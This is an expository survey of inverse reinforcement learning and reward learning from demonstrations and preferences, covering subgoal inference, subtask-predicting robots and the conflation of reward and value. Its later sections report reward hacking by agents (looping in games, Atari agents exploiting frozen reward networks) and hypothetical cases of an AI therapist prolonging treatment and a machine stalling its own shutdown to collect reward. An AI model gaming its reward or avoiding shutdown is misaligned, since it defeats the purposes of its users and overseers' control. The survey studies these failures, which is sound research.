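In the walk to the key and back, suppose $\beta$ is $\ln 9$, the only moves are left and right, and the only candidate subgoals are the key's position and the exit. The three steps left score 0.365 and the six steps right score 0.266. Treated as one stage, all nine steps score only 0.00027, because at least three of them are mistakes under either goal. This is about 0.003 times the product of the two separate scores, so the sampler nearly always keeps the stages apart. If the person had instead taken one stray step left on the way to the exit, the same ratio for joining it to the six steps right would be 0.2. Strong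 links between neighbouring moments can outweigh that, so the model can treat the step as a slip rather than a change of goal.

To predict what the person would do in a new state, the model averages over $N$ sampled arrangements and over the subgoals still plausible for the stage that the state belongs to:

$$P(a \mid s, D) \approx \frac{1}{N} \sum_{n=1}^{N} \sum_g P\big(g \mid D, c^{(n)}\big)\, P(a \mid s, g)$$

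The version that ties subgoals to states yields one policy for the whole environment, while the version that ties them to moments yields a separate policy for each stage. Averaging is useful because recordings can be consistent with more than one subgoal too. In one of the test mazes, any square in three different corridors explained the recorded path equally well.

Šošić and colleagues tested the version tied to states in randomly generated worlds with 100 states and ten actions. The simulated expert acted for ten steps per run and took the best action 90% of the time. When few states carried a reward, subgoal methods needed much less data than maximum-margin and maximum-entropy IRL. When many states did, Michini and How's method performed much worse, but Šošić and colleagues' method still beat every alternative.

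The researchers also guided a robot arm by hand through eight movement tasks and marked the subgoals themselves. The version tied to moments located these subgoals with an average error more than 70% lower than that of Michini and How's method. The researchers call their labels for where the stages end somewhat subjective near the switching points. The method also needs a finite list of states and actions, and it must solve a planning problem for every candidate subgoal.

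### Who chooses the subgoals

A person can name the subgoals directly. *Human-Interactive Subgoal Supervision for Efficient Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Pan, Ohn-Bar and colleagues, 2018) describes a method in which a person gives one or two full demonstrations and marks the states that every successful route must pass through. The learner infers an initial reward function and attempts the task one subgoal at a time. If it takes more than a set number of steps beyond the minimum to reach a subgoal, the person demonstrates only that part of the task. The learner then updates the reward function using the new demonstration and its failed attempt.

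Pan and colleagues tested this on grids of 12 by 12, 16 by 16 and 32 by 32 squares and on a car-parking task with about 5,000 states. They compared it with maximum-entropy IRL trained on full demonstrations, with an interactive learner that asked for a new demonstration of the whole task after a failure, and with one that used random subgoals. Their method generally reached a given level of performance with fewer demonstrated steps, although they show the savings only as curves, with no overall figure. Random subgoals worked on the smallest grid, where some fell near the important places by chance, but failed on the 16-by-16 grid.

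The results give little evidence of how much human effort the method saves, because a shortest-path algorithm produced the demonstrations, although a person chose the subgoals. The comparison with maximum-entropy IRL may also be unfair. All the methods trained for the same number of rounds, and Pan and colleagues suspect that maximum-entropy IRL needed longer because it had more data to fit.

Alternatively, the learner can find its own subgoals. In *Curricular Subgoals for Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Liu, Qing and colleagues (2023) train five networks to estimate action values and treat disagreement among them as a sign of uncertainty. The learner moves along an expert's recording until it reaches a state where the disagreement jumps to more than five times its running average, and makes that state the next subgoal. It practises with a reward for approaching the subgoal and a second,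 learned reward that steers it towards the expert's actions. It repeats this process until the recording has no such jumps left.

They gave this method and six others 25 demonstrations each in four simulated driving tasks. The table shows the average share of the route each method completed, where the expert's score is 1. The last column is for a reinforcement learner that had no demonstrations but received a reward based on its actual distance from the destination.

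| Task | Learner-chosen subgoals | Best of the six others | Behaviour cloning | Distance reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Highway | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Merging | 0.92 | 0.49 | 0.13 | 0.06 |
| Intersection | 0.86 | 0.36 | 0.14 | 0.11 |
| Roundabout | 0.74 | 0.13 | 0.04 | 0.09 |

With a single demonstration, the subgoal method still did far better than the others on the intersection and the roundabout. More demonstrations barely helped the others on the roundabout, and on the intersection none of them got beyond 40% of the expert's performance. The subgoal method was also the only one to earn a positive total reward for moving a ball with a robot hand, but it did only about as well as the best competitor, IQ-Learn, at steering a four-legged robot through a maze.

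The last column shows that having the destination as a goal didn't help a learner that couldn't find a way there. Distance is a crude objective for driving because it leaves out avoiding other cars, so the comparison doesn't show that a good final objective would also have failed. The method needs fewer demonstrations but still requires practice in a simulator. Liu and colleagues also assume that the expert is optimal and say that the method doesn't suit tasks made of repeated short skills.

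The subgoals people mark in Pan and colleagues' method describe the task, because every route goes through them, whereas those in Liu and colleagues' method mark the limit of the learner's competence. On the roundabout, the learner used the first exit as a subgoal, although the expert only drove past it. The exit was a useful place to practise staying on the roundabout, but its use as a subgoal isn't evidence that the expert wanted to reach it.

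### Why subgoals need less data

Dividing a task into shorter stages leaves fewer sequences of actions to consider. With four possible actions at each step, a nine-step task has 262,144 possible sequences, while each of three three-step stages has 64. A mistake in one stage also has fewer steps in which to grow before the next subgoal gives the learner a new target.

The learner needs to infer only a local reward for each stage. If a subgoal is one of 100 states, and each recorded step rules out half of the remaining candidates, seven steps are enough to find it. For a general reward function in the same world, the learner must infer at least 100 separate numbers. Much of this difference comes from assuming that the person was heading for a single state. If that assumption is badly wrong, the learner may explain the behaviour with a series of subgoals that the person never had.

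Different tasks also share stages. People fetch keys to open doors, start cars and lock up at night, so a recording of any of these tasks can teach a learner to fetch keys. A learner that treats each task as a whole has to learn to fetch keys separately for each one.

### Inferring a final goal from someone who uses subgoals

People's reliance on subgoals can also help a learner infer what they ultimately want. *Exploring Hierarchy-Aware Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Cundy and Filan, 2018) gives the example of someone who takes a taxi across a city because they considered only walking and taxis, and didn't think of borrowing a friend's bicycle. A learner that assumes the person considered every possible journey may conclude that they enjoy sitting in taxis.

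Their demonstrator model gives the person a set of **options**. An option is a ready-made skill, with states where it can start, a policy to follow and a rule for when it ends. Single actions count as options too. The person chooses among options by the noisy-rational rule, according to how well each serves the final reward $\theta$. The learner sees only the actions $\tau$, so it adds up every sequence of options $o_i$ that could have produced them:

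$$P(\theta \mid \tau) \propto P(\theta) \sum_i P(\tau \mid o_i)\, P(o_i \mid \theta)$$

Cundy and Filan tried this on a simulated taxi driver in a grid of 25 squares. The driver had a practised route to a square beside one of the landmarks and used it even when a more direct route existed. The learner had to infer which squares, if any, the driver could enter without penalty, choosing among about 6.7 million possible reward functions. After five recordings it gave the true reward a probability of 0.55, compared with less than 0.03 for ordinary Bayesian IRL. It wasn't given the driver's options, but it was given a short list of likely destinations and the correct $\beta$. In a related test, the probability that ordinary IRL gave the true reward fell as it received more recordings.

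The improvement was smaller with real people. In the online game Wikispeedia, players click from one Wikipedia article to another, trying to reach a target in as few clicks as possible. The learner saw the start of a game and had to pick the target from two articles equally far away. Its accuracy rose from 62% to 66% when it modelled the player as navigating through about 150 familiar articles. That was about as good as a method based on the similarity of the articles' text, but worse than one with hand-designed features.

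In this model, the subgoals explain the person's route, and the final reward explains why they set out. The drawback is the amount of computation required, since the number of option sequences that fit a recording can grow exponentially. Cundy and Filan say that their method for inferring unknown options wouldn't scale even to the 150 options they used for Wikispeedia.

### Robots that predict the next subtask

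Recent robots use subgoals in the form of short phrases. They run on vision-language-action models, which are networks that turn camera images and a written instruction into movements. Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, describe one from the company Physical Intelligence. Given an instruction such as "put away the dishes", it first predicts a subtask such as "pick up the plate", and then predicts the movements for it. If $\ell$ is the instruction, $\hat\ell$ the subtask and $o$ what the robot observes, the model factors into two parts:

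$$\pi(a, \hat\ell \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat\ell)\;\pi(\hat\ell \mid o, \ell)$$

Annotators supplied subtasks by labelling the stages in the recordings, and expert users did so by choosing one spoken command after another to steer the robot through chores.

This division lets the robot learn stages from very different sources. Only 2.4% of the examples in the first phase of training came from mobile robots doing housework. Black and colleagues tested the robot in three real homes that were not in the training data, with ten trials of each task. The robot succeeded consistently at jobs lasting two to five minutes, such as putting dishes in a sink or clothes in a laundry basket. In mock homes, a version trained on data from 104 locations did about as well as one also trained in the test homes. The full model clearly beat two earlier models without subtask labels, but those also lacked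 its web data, so the comparison doesn't show how much the subtasks helped.

*τ0-VLA* (Cai, Cai and colleagues, 2026) makes a more direct comparison by giving the same movement policy either the whole instruction, as in a flat system, or one predicted subtask at a time. Predicting subtasks substantially raised the success rate on cleaning, cooking, tea-making and laundry tasks that lasted up to 12 minutes. When the system has low confidence in its prediction of the next subtask, it generates several candidates, predicts the camera image each would produce, and scores those images against the overall instruction. This search made its choice of subtask more accurate in both familiar and altered settings.

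### Steps that have become pointless or impossible

A learner that has learned subgoals can adapt well to changes within a stage of the task. If somebody moves the key to another shelf, a learner whose subgoal is to have the key can plan a new route to it. But the list of subgoals does not include the reason for getting the key, so the learner has no basis for skipping that step when the door is already open.

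Keeping track of progress solves only part of this problem. Cai and colleagues train their system to correct its record of what it has already done, which should help it skip finished steps. An open door makes "unlock the door" look finished, but "get the key" still looks undone, even though the key was needed only to unlock the door. Under Pan and colleagues' definition, getting the key is no longer a subgoal, because a successful route need not include it. But their learner keeps the list of subgoals that the person gave it when the door was locked.

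When a step becomes impossible, a learner that has only the subgoals can't judge whether an alternative would work, because that depends on a goal it never learned. For example, if the key to a locked door has snapped, a person who wants to get out can try the window or phone the caretaker. The learner can keep trying to get the key, or stop and report that it failed.

Robots that predict subtasks are better placed to avoid useless steps, because the part that chooses the next step also receives the overall instruction. In Cai and colleagues' system, an instruction to leave the room could count against fetching a key when the door is already open, provided that the scoring network counts the open door as progress. That instruction is a further goal, which a person had to state because the robot didn't infer it from the demonstrations. In Black and colleagues' model, the part that moves the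 arms never receives the overall instruction, so once the other part has chosen "get the key", the robot will fetch it even if it isn't needed.

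## What happens when means are treated as ends

A robot that fetches a key nobody needs wastes only a little time, but treating a means as good in itself can do far more harm. If Alice, in the earlier example, eats vegetables only for her health, they have high value for her but little reward, or negative reward if she dislikes the taste. An assistant that infers from her choice that vegetables are rewarding makes an error that Marklund and colleagues call **conflation of reward and value**, which means assigning reward to a state for what it leads to.

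Marklund and colleagues constructed a small example in which a machine gets reward for being in the states that people value on the way to a goal. The machine does as badly as possible, even though one would expect it to follow the route that people take.

### Measuring the mixture

Their example never ends, so they rank policies by average reward per step. The value of a state is then the extra reward, above the average, that a person can expect after starting there:

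$$V_*(s) = \lim_{\gamma \to 1} \mathbb{E}\left[\sum_{t=0}^{\infty} \gamma^t \big(r(S_t) - r_*\big) \,\middle|\, S_0 = s\right]$$

Here $r$ is the person's true reward function, $r_*$ is the highest average reward that any policy can earn, and the expectation assumes that the machine follows the best policy. The machine itself optimises a **proxy**, $\hat r$, which is somebody's estimate of $r$. The proxy conflates reward and value if it is a mixture of them:

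$$c\,\hat r(s) + k = (1-\kappa)\, r(s) + \kappa\, V_*(s)$$

The positive number $c$ and the constant $k$ allow for rescaling and shifting, which don't affect the best policy here. The **degree of conflation**, $\kappa$, is greater than 0 and at most 1. At $\kappa = 1$ the proxy ranks states purely by their value.

### A machine that stops one step short

The example has a common state, an instrumental state and a terminal state. The person wants the machine to visit the terminal state as often as possible, and the machine can reach it only through the instrumental state. In the table, the terminal reward is 20 and the chance of leaving the common state is 0.02 per step.

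| State | True reward | What the machine can do there | Value, relative to the common state |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common | 0 | Stay, or try to reach the instrumental state, which works 2% of the time | 0 |
| Instrumental | −1 | Stay, or move to the terminal state | 18.27 |
| Terminal | 20 | Return to the common state | 19.63 |

The best policy always moves on. It spends 50 steps on average in the common state and one step in each of the others, so it earns 20 − 1 = 19 every 52 steps, or about 0.365 per step.

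Suppose the proxy is correct except that it scores the instrumental state at 0.4 instead of −1. A machine that always moves on earns 20.4 units of proxy reward every 52 steps, or about 0.392 a step. Staying in the instrumental state earns 0.4 a step, so a machine that maximizes the proxy stays there forever. Its true reward is then −1 a step, the worst possible average in this environment, whereas it would earn 0 by never leaving the common state.

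The threshold follows from the same comparison. If the proxy scores the instrumental state at $x$, staying there is better than moving on when

$$x > \frac{20 + x}{52}, \quad\text{that is, when}\quad x > \frac{20}{51} \approx 0.392$$

The failure begins when the degree of conflation in the mixture reaches about 0.072, so a proxy that is nearly 93% true reward can produce the worst possible behaviour.

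The reason is that the machine can spend all its time in the instrumental state but at most one step in 52 in the terminal state. An extra unit of proxy reward in the instrumental state can therefore raise its average reward 52 times as much as one in the terminal state. Let $\varepsilon$ be the chance of leaving the common state and $M$ the terminal reward. When $\varepsilon$ is small and $M$ is large, the machine gets stuck at a degree of conflation of roughly $\varepsilon + 1/M$. A larger terminal reward makes the problem worse because it raises the value of the state just before the terminal state.

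Theorem 1 states that, in this example, the best policy under the proxy averages −1 for any fixed minimum degree of conflation, however small, once $M$ is large enough and $\varepsilon$ small enough. The proof, in the extended version of the paper by Marklund and colleagues, requires $\varepsilon$ to be below a third of that degree and $M$ to be above 9 divided by the square of the degree. For a degree of 0.1, this means a terminal reward above 900, but a reward of 20 can be enough, as the table shows.

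Marklund and colleagues identify two conditions that make an environment prone to this failure. The machine can't return often to the states with high reward, and it can return often to some state that has high value but whose own reward is well below average. Without the first condition, the failure wouldn't occur in the example. If the machine could always leave the common state on its first attempt, it would keep visiting the terminal state even at a degree of conflation of 1.

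The result also depends on how the example ranks policies. It uses their long-run average reward, so a reward in the distant future counts as much as one now. With a discount factor of 0.9, the machine would stop at the instrumental state only if the proxy scored that state above about 2.3.

Theorem 1 applies only to this example. Marklund and colleagues leave a general theorem to future work and say an exact mixture of reward and value is unlikely in practice. They argue that in real environments, people's expectations about the future influence the rewards that machines learn from them.

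### How a learner comes to reward the means

Designers sometimes conflate means with ends by adding rewards for progress. Marklund and colleagues recount two well-known results. In one, a program rewarded for hitting targets along the course of a boat-racing game learned to drive in circles and hit the same ones repeatedly without finishing the lap. In the other, a simulated cyclist rewarded for moving closer to its destination learned to ride in circles around it.

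Conflation can also come from preference data. In a common approach, people watch pairs of short clips of a machine's behaviour and choose the better one. The learner assumes that people compare the total reward in each clip. However, someone watching a few chess moves will usually prefer the clip in which their side captures the queen, because they expect the capture to lead to a win. They are judging the clip partly by the value of its last position.

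Theorem 2 covers the simplest case, in which both clips begin in a state $s_0$ and last one step, ending in $s_1$ or $s_1'$. The person compares $r(s_0) + V_*(s_1)$ with $r(s_0) + V_*(s_1')$. The learner assumes that the person is comparing $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1)$ with $\hat r(s_0) + \hat r(s_1')$. The terms for the starting state cancel, so the learner predicts the person's choices correctly only if

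$$\hat r(s_1) - \hat r(s_1') = V_*(s_1) - V_*(s_1')$$

If data is unlimited and the comparisons connect all the states, directly or through a chain, the learned reward is the value function plus a constant, and the degree of conflation is 1.

Theorem 3 applies this learned reward to the three-state example. With a 0.02 chance of leaving the common state, the machine gets stuck whenever the terminal reward is above about 1.02. The trip reduces the total reward by 1, so the machine gets stuck in nearly every case where the person would want it to make the trip. Marklund and colleagues also say that longer clips lead to a mixture of reward and value, with equally bad results, but they don't prove this.

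Theorem 2 concerns choices between very short clips, and Marklund and colleagues don't extend it to demonstrations. The same failure could happen with demonstrations, because a learner that assumes a one-step horizon can mistake a far-sighted demonstrator's values for rewards. In the three-state example, the learned rewards could then be 0, 18.27 and 19.63. These fit a demonstrator who always moves on, because the next state on the route always has a higher learned reward.

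A machine that also looked only one step ahead would act correctly on this reward, but one that looked two steps ahead wouldn't. In the instrumental state, the two-step machine's best plan is to stay for one step and then move on, for a total of 37.9, compared with 19.6 for moving on immediately. After staying, it makes the same plan again, so it never moves on. The danger is greatest when the learner infers the reward assuming a short horizon and the machine then pursues it over a longer one.

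A learner that assumes the right horizon has some protection. A far-sighted person who scored the instrumental state above 0.392 would stay there, so a demonstrator always moving on is evidence against the proxy that scores it 0.4. The demonstration doesn't rule out a score of 0.3, however. That score does no harm in the demonstrator's environment, but if the chance of leaving the common state falls to 0.01, the threshold falls to about 0.198, and a machine with that score stays in the instrumental state.

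### Safer ways to reward progress

A reward for progress need not have this effect. The next table shows average rewards in the three-state example when the designer adds each state's value to its reward, uses the value as a potential for shaping, or replaces the reward with the advantage.

| What the machine optimises | Average if it stays in the instrumental state | Average if it always moves on |
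|---|---|---|
| True reward | −1 | 0.365 |
| True reward plus the state's value | 17.27 | 1.09 |
| True reward with shaping, using value as the potential | −1 | 0.365 |
| Advantage | −1.365 | 0 |

Potential-based shaping rewards the machine for reaching the instrumental state but not for staying there, and the machine loses that credit when it returns to the common state. Adding the value itself to the reward gives the machine 18.27 at every step it stays.

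The **advantage** of an action is its action value minus the value of the state, $A_*(s,a) = Q_*(s,a) - V_*(s)$. It is zero for the best action and negative for any worse one. In this example it equals the shaped reward minus the best possible average, so it ranks policies in the same order as the true reward.

*Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues, 2023) considers people who judge a clip by its regret, which is how far it falls short of the best behaviour. If a learner assumes that these people are adding up rewards, it learns the advantage and mistakes it for a reward. The paper suggests that this may explain why the common approach, which makes that assumption, tends to work well in practice even though it describes people's preferences poorly.

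Using the exact advantage as the reward preserves the best policy. But Marklund and colleagues report that Knox and colleagues' agents did poorly in a set of episodic environments when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. The locked room illustrates one way this could happen. With the key in hand and a discount factor of 0.9, leaving has an advantage of 0 and waiting a step has an advantage of −0.1. If a small error turns −0.1 into +0.01, waiting forever is worth 0.1 and leaving is still worth 0, so the machine stays in the room.

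Marklund and Van Roy (2024), in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories*, prove that even an exact advantage preserves the ranking of policies only in the environment used to calculate it. Advantages calculated for the locked room can still favour fetching the key when the door is open. Potential-based shaping preserves the ranking even when the environment changes.

### Ladders, windows and dropped balls

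The best-known evidence comes from *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari* (2018), in which Ibarz, Leike and colleagues trained agents on nine games without giving them the score. They first trained the policy to copy an expert's recorded play, a method called cloning. They then kept the recordings in the training data and penalized the agent if its value estimate for the expert's action did not exceed its estimates for other actions by a set margin.

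The agent's reward came from a separate network trained on comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. The fullest version used 6,800 comparisons. Some runs also used demonstrations directly to train the reward network, by adding as many as 1,000 automatic comparisons that ranked a clip from the expert above a clip from the agent.

Ibarz and colleagues then froze reward networks from successful runs and trained new agents on them from scratch. In Hero, Montezuma's Revenge and Private Eye, the new agents did much worse than the originals. Their predicted reward rose while their game score fell sharply.

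In Montezuma's Revenge, the player has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. In Private Eye, it moved left and right below a window where a suspect was hiding instead of jumping up to catch him. Marklund and colleagues interpret both behaviours as conflation of reward and value. The learned reward was high in anticipation of an action the agent never took, and the agent could repeat the behaviour indefinitely. The Private Eye agent sometimes jumped and missed, which they attribute to a separate problem, a reward for nearly catching the suspect.

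The behaviour fits the three-state example, but people's expectations may not have caused it. Ibarz and colleagues chose the best of several runs and had only one run of each experiment with human judges, so the comparisons used to train the frozen networks apparently came from a program that chose the clip with the higher game score. They attribute the loopholes to slight errors in the reward networks' timing of rewards over short intervals. Automatic comparisons may also have contributed if the frozen networks came from runs that used them, because these comparisons favour whatever the expert was doing, including climbing the ladder. The automatic comparisons improved performance in the same three games, where good play is hard to discover by exploration.

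The runs with human judges give clearer evidence of people rewarding means. Ibarz and colleagues had told the judges to consider only the outcome visible in each clip. In Pong and Breakout, the judges still valued hitting the ball over scoring points, so the agent sometimes benefited from dropping the ball to get an easy hit on the restart. In games that require a lot of exploration, the judges preferred clips where the agent seemed to explore in particular directions, and the resulting rewards trapped it in repetitive, fruitless behaviour. The judges' hints did help in one game, Beamrider, where human judgments worked better than the program's.

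Ibarz and colleagues saw persistent exploitation of the reward network only when it was frozen. When judges kept comparing clips during training, they could penalize a bad behavior as soon as it became common. This worked in games where the mistake was visible within seconds.

A newer example comes from *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025). An agent in a small grid is supposed to water all the tomatoes, and the true reward function rewards only the first visit to each. A reward function learned from comparisons rewarded being in any square with a tomato, so the agent stayed in one. The paper calls this a conflation of instrumental and terminal goals and cites Marklund and colleagues. It may be a simpler mistake, since the learned function rewarded the right squares but kept rewarding them after the tomatoes had been watered.

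### Two hypothetical cases

Marklund and colleagues also describe two hypothetical examples of this failure outside games. In the first, an AI therapist treats people with obsessive-compulsive disorder. Human therapists often expose patients to whatever triggers a compulsion and ask them to resist the compulsion, perhaps for a minute at first and then for longer. If the AI learns its reward from choices between transcripts of such sessions, it may learn to reward short periods of resistance, which therapists value as a step towards a cure. The AI could then collect more reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely than by curing the patient, who would no longer need therapy.

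Marklund and colleagues acknowledge that a responsible company would notice this and fix it. But they worry that the machine would then start repeating another step, and that the company would have to keep writing special fixes.

In the other case, a user wants to shut a machine down, and the machine receives some reward for each step towards shutdown. If it can repeat those steps, it may avoid the last one, because that would end the reward. This differs from the usual worry, which is that a machine with almost any goal has a reason to stay on because it can't achieve the goal once it is off.

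### Separating goals from expectations

Marklund and Van Roy propose that the learner should allow for people's expectations when it interprets their choices. They model a person as scoring each clip by its **bootstrapped return**, which is the reward in the clip plus the person's estimate of what will follow:

$$\sum_{t=0}^{T-1} r(s_t, a_t) + V(s_T)$$

The learner fits both $r$ and $V$ to the choices, then gives the machine only $r$. The person's estimate $V$ doesn't need to be accurate. In one of the paper's examples, a person wants a robot to reach some treasure quickly and wrongly believes that a robot leaving the left edge of the grid will reappear on the right. This person may prefer clips in which the robot heads left. A learner that assumes the person's beliefs are correct can infer a large reward for going left. The proposed model can instead attribute the choice to a high $V$ at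 the left edge and still recover the reward for the treasure.

The effect is clearest when two clips end in the same state. In the three-state example, one clip could start in the common state and the other in the instrumental state, and both could then pass through the instrumental state to the terminal one. The estimate $V$ is the same for both clips, so it cancels, and their scores differ only by the rewards of the starting states, 0 and −1. Under the standard choice formula, the person prefers the first clip about 73% of the time. From enough such choices, the learner can tell that being in the instrumental state is penalized, even though the person is glad to see the machine reach it.

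Marklund and Van Roy prove that the separation works under two assumptions. The first is that some reward function represents the person's preferences over infinite futures. The second is that the person prefers one clip to another exactly when they prefer the future they imagine following it. Under these assumptions, if $r$ and $V$ together match all of the person's preferences between clips, $r$ ranks infinite futures correctly. The second assumption includes a belief that nothing in a clip permanently affects the long run, which would be false if the machine could drop the only key down a drain.

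They tested the method on a grid of 25 squares with two simulated people. Both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner, but one believed it could pass through the outer walls and come out on the opposite side. The learner recovered the same reward from both people's choices. It needed about 15,000 choices to reduce the typical error to 0.1 on a scale from 0 to 1. Learning was slower when the people's estimates of the future were larger, and comparing clips with the same ending sped it up. The simulated people chose exactly as the model assumes, so the test doesn't show that real people choose this way.

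The model also works if people ignore the future, because $V$ can then be zero everywhere. The model fails if people judge each action by its advantage and are wrong about how the environment works. The two older models that Marklund and Van Roy consider also fail in that case.

The method requires comparisons, so a developer who has only demonstrations can't apply it directly. Marklund and Van Roy point out that a demonstration shows a person's actions but not necessarily whether the person's goals were met. Someone comparing clips can also judge the outcomes.

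The learner also has to observe everything the person's reward depends on. *Reward Learning* (Van Roy, 2025) adds that people may keep track of the world in their own way, so the learner has to infer both what they score and how they score it. In complex environments, people may need to compare more and longer clips than they have time for.

Marklund and colleagues doubt that any method will separate means from ends perfectly. The three-state example shows how accurate a method might have to be. With true rewards scaled from 0 to 1, raising the instrumental state's score by about 0.066 is enough to keep the machine there. The typical error on the grid was still larger than that after 15,000 choices.

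## Modelling the demonstrator's mistakes, beliefs and long plans

To separate what people want from what they expect, a learner has to assume something about how the two produce behaviour. It needs to assume very little to infer near goals, since someone who reaches for a key almost certainly wants the key. To work out why that person is leaving the room, the learner also has to judge what they know about the buses, whether they thought of the window, and how much effort they will make now for something they want later. If each inference is right 90% of the time and the errors are independent, a conclusion that depends on a chain of ten inferences is right only 35% of the time.

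### Ninety-nine dull days

Steinhardt and Evans, in an essay for the AI Alignment Forum's sequence on value learning, imagine a person who does dull work for 99 days to reach an important goal on day 100. A model in which the person enjoys dull work will predict 99 of the 100 days correctly. A model with the right goal can predict all 100, but only if it also captures how the work leads to the goal, and if it gets two days wrong, it is less accurate than the first model. Anyone who then picks the more accurate model will pick the wrong goal, and will expect the person to keep doing the dull work even after a shortcut to the goal opens up.

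Log loss, the measure that behaviour cloning minimises, leaves a learner with the right goal more room for small errors than counting correct predictions does, though still not much. Suppose the first learner gives dull work a probability of 0.99 every day. Its log loss is about 5.6 over the 100 days, of which 4.6 comes from the last day. A learner with the right goal gets a lower loss if it gives each of the person's actual choices a probability of about 0.95.

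Steinhardt and Evans raise an objection to their own example. The details of how people work can show what the work is for. For instance, a student who skips every topic that won't be on the exam probably isn't studying for fun. A learner that knows the goal could predict such details, so it would do best under a fine-grained score.

They reply with an example from the history of language modelling. Linguists had good reason to think that sentences have a tree structure, yet programs built around trees did worse than programs that predicted each word from the few before it. The structure mattered mainly in uncommon sentences, so getting it right barely improved the average score. Similarly, a model that captures the demonstrator's goals could predict behaviour less accurately than one that doesn't, though the example doesn't show that this usually happens. Steinhardt and Evans suggest giving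 extra weight to the predictions most closely tied to the goal, but this requires knowing which predictions those are.

### Alice puts off her paper

In another of Steinhardt and Evans's examples, a different Alice has nine days to write a paper. Doing the work gives her a reward of $-1$, and finishing gives her a reward $R$ that shrinks very slightly with each day of delay. She waits until the last possible day.

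A person with an ordinary discount factor would not do this. Suppose the reward comes a day after the work. Working today is worth $-1 + \gamma R$, and working tomorrow is worth $\gamma(-1 + \gamma R)$. If the first number is positive, it is larger than the second, so such a person does the work at once or never. A **hyperbolic discounter** instead divides the value of anything $d$ days away by $1 + kd$, which makes the first day of delay count for more than later ones. With $k = 1$ and $R = 2.5$, the two options look like this:

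$$\text{today: } -1 + \frac{2.5}{2} = 0.25 \qquad\qquad \text{tomorrow: } -\frac{1}{2} + \frac{2.5}{3} \approx 0.33$$

Alice prefers to write the paper tomorrow, and the next day she makes the same comparison. On the last day her choice is between 0.25 and nothing, so she writes it.

Steinhardt and Evans fitted two models to Alice's behaviour. Both inferred $R$ and how noisy her choices were. The first assumed that she was otherwise optimal, while the second allowed for hyperbolic discounting of unknown strength. After six days of waiting, the first model assigned a very high probability to finishing mattering less to her than avoiding the work. When she did the work on day nine, its estimate of $R$ jumped back to about where it had started, because it now attributed the whole sequence to noise. The second model never assigned a high probability to her not caring about finishing.

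A learner would need nine days of the same person's behaviour to see this, and most data doesn't follow one person for that long. Internet services hold short records of many people. When two people do different things at the same moment, they may have different plans or be at different stages of the same plan. Steinhardt and Evans compare this to polling. If a candidate's support rises by 2 points, 2% of voters may have switched to her, or 6% may have switched to her and 4% away.

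Some companies have long records of individuals, but these cover only what people do online. The records might show a student reading course notes most evenings but not the exam or the internship that followed. Such data shows the means in detail but omits the end, so a learner that already tends to mistake one for the other is even more likely to do so.

### Goals, biases and the simplest explanation

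The second model did better with Alice because somebody had specified which bias to look for. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, argue that a learner can't work out people's goals and biases together by looking for the simplest combination that explains their behaviour.

They describe a person as a reward function $R$ and a **planner** $p$, which turns a reward function into a policy and contains all of the person's rationality and biases. The person's policy is $\pi = p(R)$. The learner has to work out which planner and reward function produced this policy. To separate this problem from any shortage of data, they assume that the learner already knows the whole policy. Here are three pairs of planner and reward function that fit any policy, applied to the locked room.

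| Explanation | Planner | Reward function | What it implies about the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Fully rational | Takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever the person does in each state, 0 for anything else | They wanted to make exactly these movements and never make a mistake |
| Fully anti-rational | Takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever the person does, 0 for anything else | They hated every movement and made the worst choice each time |
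| Goal-free | Produces this policy whatever the reward is | 0 everywhere | They wanted nothing |

The rational planner looks only one step ahead, but it loses no reward by doing so, because it receives reward at every step. Cao and colleagues mention this same imitation reward as a degenerate answer. The goal-free planner ignores the reward, so it can be paired with any reward function. More generally, this means behaviour alone cannot rule out any goal. Armstrong and Mindermann also cite a result from Everitt and colleagues that, whatever a machine does, some reward function remains possible under which its loss is at least half the largest possible loss.

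Normally one would dismiss such explanations as contrived and prefer a simpler one. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length $K$ of the shortest program that produces the planner and the reward. Take any pair $(p, R)$ that explains the behaviour, including the true one. A short piece of code can run the planner on the reward to get the policy, and another short piece can turn the policy into any of the three explanations in the table. Each of them therefore satisfies

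$$K(\text{contrived pair}) \le K(p, R) + c$$

where $c$ is the length of that extra code. The same reasoning applies to reversing both halves of the true pair, which gives a person with exactly the opposite goals who does everything wrong. Code that looks for the lowest score is about as long as code that looks for the highest, so simplicity can't tell the true goals from their opposites.

The inequality shows that the contrived explanations are nearly as simple as the simplest one, but not that the true explanation is any less simple. If $c$ were 10 bits, a prior that halves with each extra bit could still favour the true pair by about a thousand to one. Armstrong and Mindermann conjecture that the true pair is much longer. An account of someone's biases has to include a lot of detail, such as why an irrelevant number affects what people will pay for chocolate more than what they will pay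 for wine. People also disagree about which choices are rational, so an acceptable account contains information that isn't in the behaviour. This seems right to me as a description of people, but it is an argument from examples.

Recordings from more environments don't help here, because even the demonstrator's policy in every environment would be compatible with any goal. They can narrow the ambiguity that remains when the demonstrator is perfectly rational.

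### Three ways out

Armstrong and Mindermann propose building in **normative assumptions** about what people are likely to want or what counts as acting sensibly. No amount of observation can supply these assumptions. For example, assuming that people seldom make the worst available choice rules out the anti-rational explanation, and assuming that they sometimes act against their own goals rules out the fully rational one. People must already share assumptions like these, since they often agree about when somebody is being irrational.

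Such rough assumptions may be enough to infer that a person fetched a key to open a door, but they are much less useful for inferring deeper goals. Steinhardt and Evans describe Bob, a long-term smoker who would go on smoking even if an effective treatment existed, perhaps because he is in denial about the health effects. The theory that Bob values smoking accurately predicts his behaviour in many hypothetical situations. But most people, relying on what they know about addiction, would still say that an assistant shouldn't offer him cigarettes at random moments.

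A second option is to use other evidence, such as what Bob says he wants or what he chooses after thinking it over. Steinhardt and Evans report a suggestion that choices made with more time, advice and trial periods are closer to people's real values. The suggestion is sensible, but it is another normative assumption. What Bob says is also behaviour, so a learner needs some account of how his words relate to his goals. Armstrong and Mindermann point out that people's reports of their own values can change with the order of the questions, and that people are partly blind to their own biases.

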